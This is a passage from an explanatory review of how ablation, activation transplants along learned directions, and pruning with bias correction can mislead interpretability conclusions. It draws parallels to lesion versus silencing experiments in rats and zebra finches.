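They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each hidden node in the feed-forward blocks, they calculated

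score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the activation. A node that is constant within every pair scores 0, however much damage zeroing it would do.

Han and colleagues took the highest-scoring 0.1% of nodes for one task and replaced their activations with values from another input while the model performed a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, compared with 2.5% when they didn't. This is good evidence that the nodes are specific to a domain. But the paper reports only the loss of accuracy, not how often the model switched to the answer for the input that supplied the values, so the figures combine the effects of removing information and adding misleading information.

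Zero and mean ablation gave similar results in this study, but that doesn't show that zero ablation is safe in general, because the scoring had already excluded the nodes most likely to cause false positives.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) measured how far transplanted activations moved the output toward the donor's. Transplanting activations at selected tokens closed 16.2% of the gap between the two output distributions for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Those activations therefore carry some of the relevant information, but most of the difference between the outputs remained.

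### A false positive along a diagonal

Language models often seem to represent a feature as a combination of many nodes, so researchers also transplant along a direction instead of replacing whole activations. A direction d is a list of weights, one for each node, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the projection p. The transplant changes the recipient's projection to match the donor's:

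new activations = recipient's activations + (p_donor − p_recipient) × d

Transplanting a single node's value from another input can't change a constant node, because the node has the same value on every input. Transplanting along a direction, however, can move a constant node to a value that it never takes.

Consider three nodes. Node u is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, but its outgoing weight is 0. Node v is always 0 and has an outgoing weight of 2. Node r has the same values as u and supplies the answer:

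z = 0 × u + 2v + r

In the intact network, the score equals r and every classification is correct. We then transplant from a positive input into a negative one along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) of u and v. The donor's values (u, v) are (1, 0) and the recipient's are (−1, 0), so their projections onto the diagonal are 1/√2 and −1/√2. These differ by √2, so the transplant adds √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1) to the recipient's values, changing them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

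| Transplanted from the positive input | u | v | r | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| r | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| u and v, in full | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The diagonal of u and v | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Node u has no effect on the output, and v carries 0 bits because it never varies. Transplanting the diagonal still changes the output exactly as transplanting r does, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network gets the label from u and v. The transplant turns the difference in u into a change in v, which changes the score. Transplanting both nodes in full doesn't change the output, because v then keeps its usual value.

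Makelov and colleagues use this toy network with inputs of +1 and −1. They call a direction like u's causally disconnected, meaning that no change along it affects the output. They call a direction like v's dormant, meaning that replacing its value on one input with its value on another has almost no effect on the output, although other values could change the output substantially.

They also derive the most effective mixture. If the chosen direction makes an angle α with the disconnected one, the transplant moves the dormant direction by

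cos α × sin α × (difference between donor and recipient along the disconnected direction)

This is largest at 45°, where it equals half the difference. In the example, the difference is 2, which gives the value of 1 that v received. A method that searches for the strongest direction could therefore settle on a roughly equal mixture of the two.

### The experiment in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small. The block has 3,072 hidden nodes but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from the output. A change along one of these dimensions alters many nodes, but their effects cancel when the outgoing weights combine them.

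The experiment used the indirect-object task, with paired sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A typical donor began "Then, Mary and John went to the store", and its recipient began "Then, John and Mary went to the store". According to the earlier study that worked out the circuit, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and three heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to find the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but the study found no significant contribution from it.

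The researchers found directions using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that the output follows the donor as closely as possible. They trained one direction in the hidden nodes of this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Their main measure was the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the repeated one. A reduction of more than 100% in this difference means that the repeated name now scored higher on average.

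| Transplant | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward block, all hidden nodes | −8% | 0.0% |
| Its learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all dimensions | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Its learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward results resemble those from the toy network. Transplanting all the hidden nodes slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name, but transplanting one direction within them nearly halved the correct name's lead. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect by itself. That part had a length of about 0.65 and the rest about 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

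The residual-stream direction did not depend much on its disconnected part. "Disconnected" has a looser definition there, because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if the three heads that use the position signal could not read it in their queries. They also calculated the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, which required no training on the model's answers. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

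As a control, Makelov and colleagues gave the feed-forward block random weights, trained a new direction on its hidden nodes, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the lead even more than the original direction did. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for tracking names, so the control is strong evidence that a direction can succeed without one. Using 100 directions at once raised the reduction to 62% and the share of switched answers to 13%, but they report that the effect still had the same cause.

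They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Transplanting the value along a learned direction could change which fact the model recalled, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or transplanted all the block's hidden nodes. They also showed that such a transplant is closely related to a common method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This could explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

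### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the result as a fact about how networks represent information across many nodes, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that a network really uses.

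One example is node r in the toy network. The output responds to v and r in the ratio 2:1, so removing the disconnected part of r's direction changes that direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). A transplant along this shortened direction keeps only 20% of the effect, moving the score from −1 to −0.6 instead of to +1.

The 20% depends on leaving the direction at its shortened length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe a transplant along the subspace spanned by the remaining part, which means restoring its length to 1. In the toy network, this removes the loss and the score reaches +1, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger.

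The conclusion about the toy network still holds, because the test doesn't reject the diagonal either. The diagonal also moves the score to +1 when its length is restored. When its length isn't restored, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that r keeps. The toy network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same direction. This isn't true of a GPT-2 block, which has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

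Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by how much the correct name's lead shrinks. If the model prefers the correct name by 50.5% to 49.5%, lowering that name's probability to 50.25% would halve the lead without changing the answer. They regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The correct name usually leads by much more than in that example. Makelov and colleagues give an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33:1. Reducing the difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6.5:1, a substantial change that usually leaves the answer the same. Several heads contribute to the position signal, so changing one component would rarely switch the answer.

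The criticism of the experiment on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the donor's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues switched about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the feed-forward block's hidden nodes. They infer that the hidden nodes carry hardly any information about name position. But Makelov and colleagues found that the disconnected part of their direction clearly separated the two name orders, so the information was present, and the low percentage suggests that later layers don't use it.

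One could also describe the block as containing two useful directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network, rotating the axes makes the diagonal look like the direction that carries the signal. They consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because it would have to be almost exact and would probably have to occur in many blocks. Rotating the axes also doesn't change v's value, which is 0 for every input, so v can't pass on information in the intact network.

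A direction can outperform a full transplant without being a false positive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the residual-stream direction also outperformed the full transplant, with a reduction of 140.7% compared with 123.6%. The training objective can inflate the effect of a learned direction. Even when a direction is genuine, its effect is not a reliable measure of how much the component normally contributes.

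### Measuring how unnatural a state is

In the toy example, a researcher could have noticed that (0, 1) never occurs naturally, but not from the size of the change. The transplant moved the activations by √2, less than the distance of 2 between the donor and the recipient, and (0, 1) is as far from the origin as the natural states are. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the general point that a transplant along one direction never moves the activations farther than the natural difference between the two inputs.

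Transplanting ordinary values one node at a time can also create unnatural states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for two nodes whose natural states fill a circle of radius R. The points (R, 0) and (0, R) both lie on the circle. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (R, R), which is √2 × R from the center, so it lies outside the circle. With enough pairs of points, the same happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the nodes.

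Grant and colleagues measured how far altered states were from natural ones in three common kinds of intervention, including DAS. They used the straight-line distance between each natural state and its altered version, and the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. Altered states were farther from natural states than natural states were from each other, although the researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate a method.

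An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the change lies entirely along disconnected directions. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs. In their example, the sum of three ReLU nodes determines the class, and the third node is 0 for every natural input. To turn class B into class A, they add the difference between the two class averages to the activations in the previous layer. For one of the two class-B inputs, this activates the first node, which is also active for some natural class-A inputs. For the other, it activates only the third node. The output is class A both times, so it doesn't show which node was responsible.

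When the researchers move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, the third node switches off and the network no longer reports class A. They take this to confirm that the hidden pathway caused the effect. But that mixture is the average of the two natural class-A states, and the network doesn't classify that average as class A. The node's activity is better evidence, since it is 0 for all natural inputs and 0.5 after the intervention.

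*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks for unnatural states automatically. It uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the altered state, μ is the average natural state, and Σ records how the activations vary together. For one node, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags values above 2 and labels a flagged change pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs.

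This measure is sensitive to the changes that cause false positives. Node v has a standard deviation of 0, so moving it to 1 puts it infinitely many standard deviations from its mean. Zeroing the constant node h₁ does the same. The threshold needs care when a component has many dimensions, because a typical natural state of 100 independent, normally distributed activations already has a distance of about 10. The label also depends on the size of the effect, so an informative node that moves slightly outside its usual range could count as pernicious.

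Researchers can also try to avoid unnatural states while training a direction. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each altered state toward the average of natural states with the intended features. In a small artificial task, training with a version of this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the output still followed the donor more than 99% of the time. Directions that produced less natural states also performed worse on a related task, where the distance explained 73% of the variation in performance.

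The penalty reduces all departures from natural states, including harmless ones. Grant and colleagues caution that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for identifying the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by constructing interventions whose correct classification is known in advance, so researchers can use them to score detection methods.

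## Removal followed by readjustment

Most ablations and transplants leave the rest of the network unchanged, so some of the damage may come only from later layers receiving unfamiliar values. One way to test this is to let the rest of the system adjust after the removal and see whether performance recovers. Engineers do this when they shrink artificial networks, as do neuroscientists when they track animals' performance after brain damage.

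### Moving the average into the next layer

Pruning is the permanent deletion of nodes or weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. An engineer can fold a constant node into the next layer's biases without changing the output, and *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) extends this to nodes that vary. It deletes the node and adds w × m, the outgoing weight times the mean activation, to the next layer's bias, which is expected to do less damage than zeroing the node. This correction is a fixed number, so it can undo the offset effect but can't carry information about the input.

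In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) measured how much the correction matters in DeiT-Base, an image classifier with 81.73% accuracy. They recorded the mean and variance of every hidden node in the feed-forward blocks, deleted half of the nodes, and then retrained the smaller network for ten passes through the training images.

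| Nodes deleted | Bias correction | Accuracy right after pruning | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those with the lowest variance | No | 26.04% | 80.62% |
| Those with the lowest variance | Yes | 66.40% | 80.99% |
| Chosen without regard to variance | Yes | 55.19% | 80.23% |

Deleting the low-variance nodes without the correction caused a loss of 55.69 percentage points, and the correction recovered 40.36 of them. Nearly three-quarters of the loss was therefore an offset effect. Because the result covers thousands of nodes together, it doesn't identify any single false positive, but it suggests that zeroing low-variance nodes can greatly exaggerate how much the network depends on their information.

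The other 15.33 points show that the nodes' variation also mattered, even though it was small. Berisha and colleagues report that the lowest-variance nodes, nearly 60% of all nodes, account for only 10% of the total variance.

The two networks that lost low-variance nodes differed in accuracy by 40.36 points before retraining and 0.37 points after. A researcher who saw only the final accuracies could not have told that the offset had mattered.

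### Selecting nodes by how much they vary

Variance alone is a risky guide, because a later layer can magnify a small variation. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, take the outgoing weights into account. Their method, FLAP, scores each channel, which in a feed-forward block is the activation of one hidden node:

score = Var(h) × Σ w²

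The sum runs over the node's outgoing weights. This is the variation part of the mean squared shift, without the offset part, which the bias correction removes. The three nodes from the earlier examples show how the two scoring methods differ.

| Node | Variance | Outgoing weight | FLAP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ (always 5) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h₂ (+1 or −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ (5.001 or 4.999) | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1 |

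An engineer who ranked nodes by variance would delete h₃ right after h₁, even though h₃ carries a full bit that determines the answer. FLAP gives h₃ the same score as h₂.

An and colleagues estimated the means and variances from 1,024 samples of text, standardized the scores within each layer, and deleted the lowest-scoring channels and attention heads without retraining. In LLaMA-7B, deleting 20% raised perplexity on WikiText from 12.62 to 14.62, and deleting 50% raised it to 31.80. They report that the bias correction reduced the damage and helped more as they deleted more.

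Their other results give a rough idea of how large this benefit is. A simpler method, which scores channels by the size of their activations and weights, reached a perplexity of 366.43 at 50%. An and colleagues got 84.79 by combining the same kind of score with the bias correction and deleting equally from every layer. The simpler method probably also deleted equally from every layer, in which case most of the improvement came from the correction. Letting the share deleted vary between layers and types of block brought perplexity down to 34.09, and switching to the FLAP score brought it to 31.80. So the choice between these two scores mattered much less than the correction.

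*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) compared pruned models with and without the bias term and found that this correction did not always improve performance. This can happen because the mean minimizes the average squared shift, which isn't the same as minimizing the loss. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that the mean is the best constant and that variance is the right way to rank nodes under two conditions: tiny changes to the activation have no first-order effect on the loss for any input, and the loss curves equally sharply for every input. If the first-order effects cancel out only on average across inputs, the mean is still the best constant, but variance can rank the nodes wrongly.

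The mean also has to come from suitable data. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) keeps FLAP's variance-based score and bias term but measures the activations on text from several domains. It also prunes in rounds, because deleting nodes in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so a mean measured on the intact model may no longer be accurate.

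Another successor, *COEC* (2026), replaces the fixed bias with a more elaborate compensation. With 30% of the model removed, it gave lower perplexity than the FLAP bias in all six models tested, for example 10.86 instead of 11.89 in Llama-3.1-8B. At 10–20%, the bias remained competitive. One would expect this if light pruning mostly removes offsets and heavier pruning also removes variation that no constant can replace.

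### Recovery through the remaining nodes

A correction that depends on the input can do more than undo an offset. In *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024), the remaining nodes take over whatever part of the deleted nodes' activity they can predict with a weighted sum. Suppose a and b are both +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and the score is

z = 2a − b

The intact network is always right because its score equals a. Removing a leaves a score of −b, which makes every answer wrong. The bias correction changes nothing because the mean of a is 0. But b predicts a perfectly, so the engineer can add the missing 2 to b's weight. This changes the weight from −1 to +1 and restores every answer, using only information that was already in b.

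Full retraining can go further because it also changes the remaining nodes' incoming weights. If an engineer deletes h₂ from the network z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10, the constant node h₁ could learn to respond to the input and replace h₂.

| Deleted node | Accuracy after deletion | With fixed bias correction | With new outgoing weights | With full retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ (constant) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
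| a (redundant) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| h₂ (only source of the answer) | 50% | 50% | 50% | Up to 100% |

Only the fixed correction distinguishes the constant node from the other two. After full retraining, deleting any of the three nodes can look harmless, even the one that supplied the answer.

*TriSP* (2026) omits FLAP's bias for a closely related reason. It retrains the pruned model with adapters (small sets of extra weights), which learn an input-dependent correction that includes whatever the fixed bias would have supplied. This is convenient for engineering, but it mixes the restored offset with relearned information.

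Even recovery after a fixed correction doesn't prove that a node is uninformative. In the earlier network z = a + b − 1.4, either copy could be replaced with its mean without reducing accuracy, although each carried a full bit. Recovery shows that the node's variation wasn't necessary for performance, but entropy must be measured to determine whether the node varied at all.

### Sudden silencing and permanent damage in animals

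Brains adjust by themselves after damage, unlike the artificial network that Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* to compare the effects of briefly silencing a brain area with those of destroying the same area.

Researchers first trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. They then injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. An hour and a half later, the rats timed far fewer presses correctly, and their paw movements lost their usual form. Yet in an earlier study by the same laboratory, rats with permanent lesions of the motor cortex still had the skill when first tested 5–10 days after surgery. Those lesions were larger than the volume the drug probably reached.

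In one rat that went through both procedures, the lowest dose of muscimol disrupted performance, but a later lesion had no effect when the researchers tested the rat ten days afterwards. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even in 50-millisecond pulses. Either too little or too much activity therefore disrupted the skill, much as moving h₁ in either direction breaks the two-node classifier.

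The second experiment used zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. A small area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is essential for the song and is thought to generate its timing. Five birds received muscimol in Nif on both sides of the brain. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young birds. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were similar to those before the operation.

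To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on that side. They attempted this in 11 birds and analyzed the recovery in the four that lost more than 80% of Nif.

| What they measured | Recovery after the lesion |
| --- | --- |
| Singing | Resumed after 1.3 hours on average, partly degraded |
| HVC activity at rest | Dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours |
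| Structure of the song | Back to its earlier form by the second day |
| HVC activity during song | Within its normal drift by the third day |
| Tempo of the song | Measurably slower for four days |

Birds that had lost Nif on both sides still sang measurably more slowly throughout the seven days of testing, so they did not fully recover.

Relearning is an unlikely explanation. The birds with lesions on both sides produced intact songs when they first sang again, and the rats recovered without practice. The birds and rats also recovered their own individual versions of the skill. In the recorded birds, the timing pattern in HVC recovered mostly overnight, when they were not singing.

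### A background input

Otchy and colleagues attribute the birds' recovery to a change in HVC. Its neurons need excitation from Nif to reach their firing threshold. When that input suddenly disappears, many of them stay silent, and HVC can't produce the sequence it normally generates internally. Over the next hours and days, the neurons become more excitable and the sequence returns.

The researchers tested this idea in a simulation of HVC with 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group triggers the next. Removing the input from Nif slowed the chain of activity and often stopped it early. The real birds' songs showed both changes after the lesion. The simulated neurons then adjusted their firing thresholds. A neuron that stayed silent during a song lowered its threshold by a millionth of a volt, and one that fired too much raised it by the same amount. After several thousand simulated songs,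 the chain had largely recovered.

This adjustment is close to a bias correction. With the simulation's settings, the average input from Nif raises a neuron's voltage by about 1 millivolt, and the threshold is 10 millivolts above the resting voltage. Lowering the threshold by 1 millivolt makes up for the missing average, just as adding 2 × 5 to the bias makes up for deleting h₁. The simulated input from Nif also fluctuates during a song, though it is the same in every song. A lower threshold can't restore those fluctuations, but the chain recovered without them.

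The simulation shows that the explanation could work, but it doesn't show that Nif provides only a background level of input in real birds. Changing the neurons' electrical resistance or the strength of their connections produced a similar recovery, and Otchy and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms. The samples were also small. An earlier study had found no obvious effect of inactivating Nif in adult birds, which Otchy and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about drug volumes.

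They call both areas permissive for the skills they tested, meaning that the behavior depends on the areas' activity but gets no essential information from it. Neither area is uninformative in general, since rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task and Nif helps young birds learn to imitate a song. The areas are therefore not strict false positives like h₁, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the silencing experiments that they store or compute the learned skill.

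### How much recovery can prove

Neuroscientists have often drawn the opposite lesson from such discrepancies. If an animal recovers after a permanent lesion, other areas may have learned to compensate, and temporary silencing seems better because it leaves no time for that. Otchy and colleagues reply that temporary silencing can disrupt the independent functions of areas the researcher never touched. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) extend the caution to inactivation studies generally, arguing that the effect of manipulating one circuit is hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the discrepancy. He thinks any one manipulation may give only a partial account because the brain works on several timescales, according to *Brain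 Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015).

Animals may also recover without relearning, because a remaining area can compensate for the lost one. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently losing one causes only temporary deficits, while losing both causes lasting ones. Each area can evidently compensate well enough for the loss of the other, so recovery from a single lesion doesn't show that the lost area supplied only a background input.

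*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, reports a rule from the literature that recovery from a permanent lesion is a hallmark of a permissive area. The eye-movement areas would meet this criterion because of redundancy, which weakens the rule. Researchers can check whether another area is acting as a backup by removing it too, but Otchy and colleagues did not do this for Nif or the motor cortex.

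A more direct test would copy the bias correction by silencing Nif while giving HVC a steady input to replace the average input it lost. If the song stayed intact from the first minutes, HVC would have had no time to relearn it, and the steady input could not have specified the song. Otchy and colleagues did not try this.
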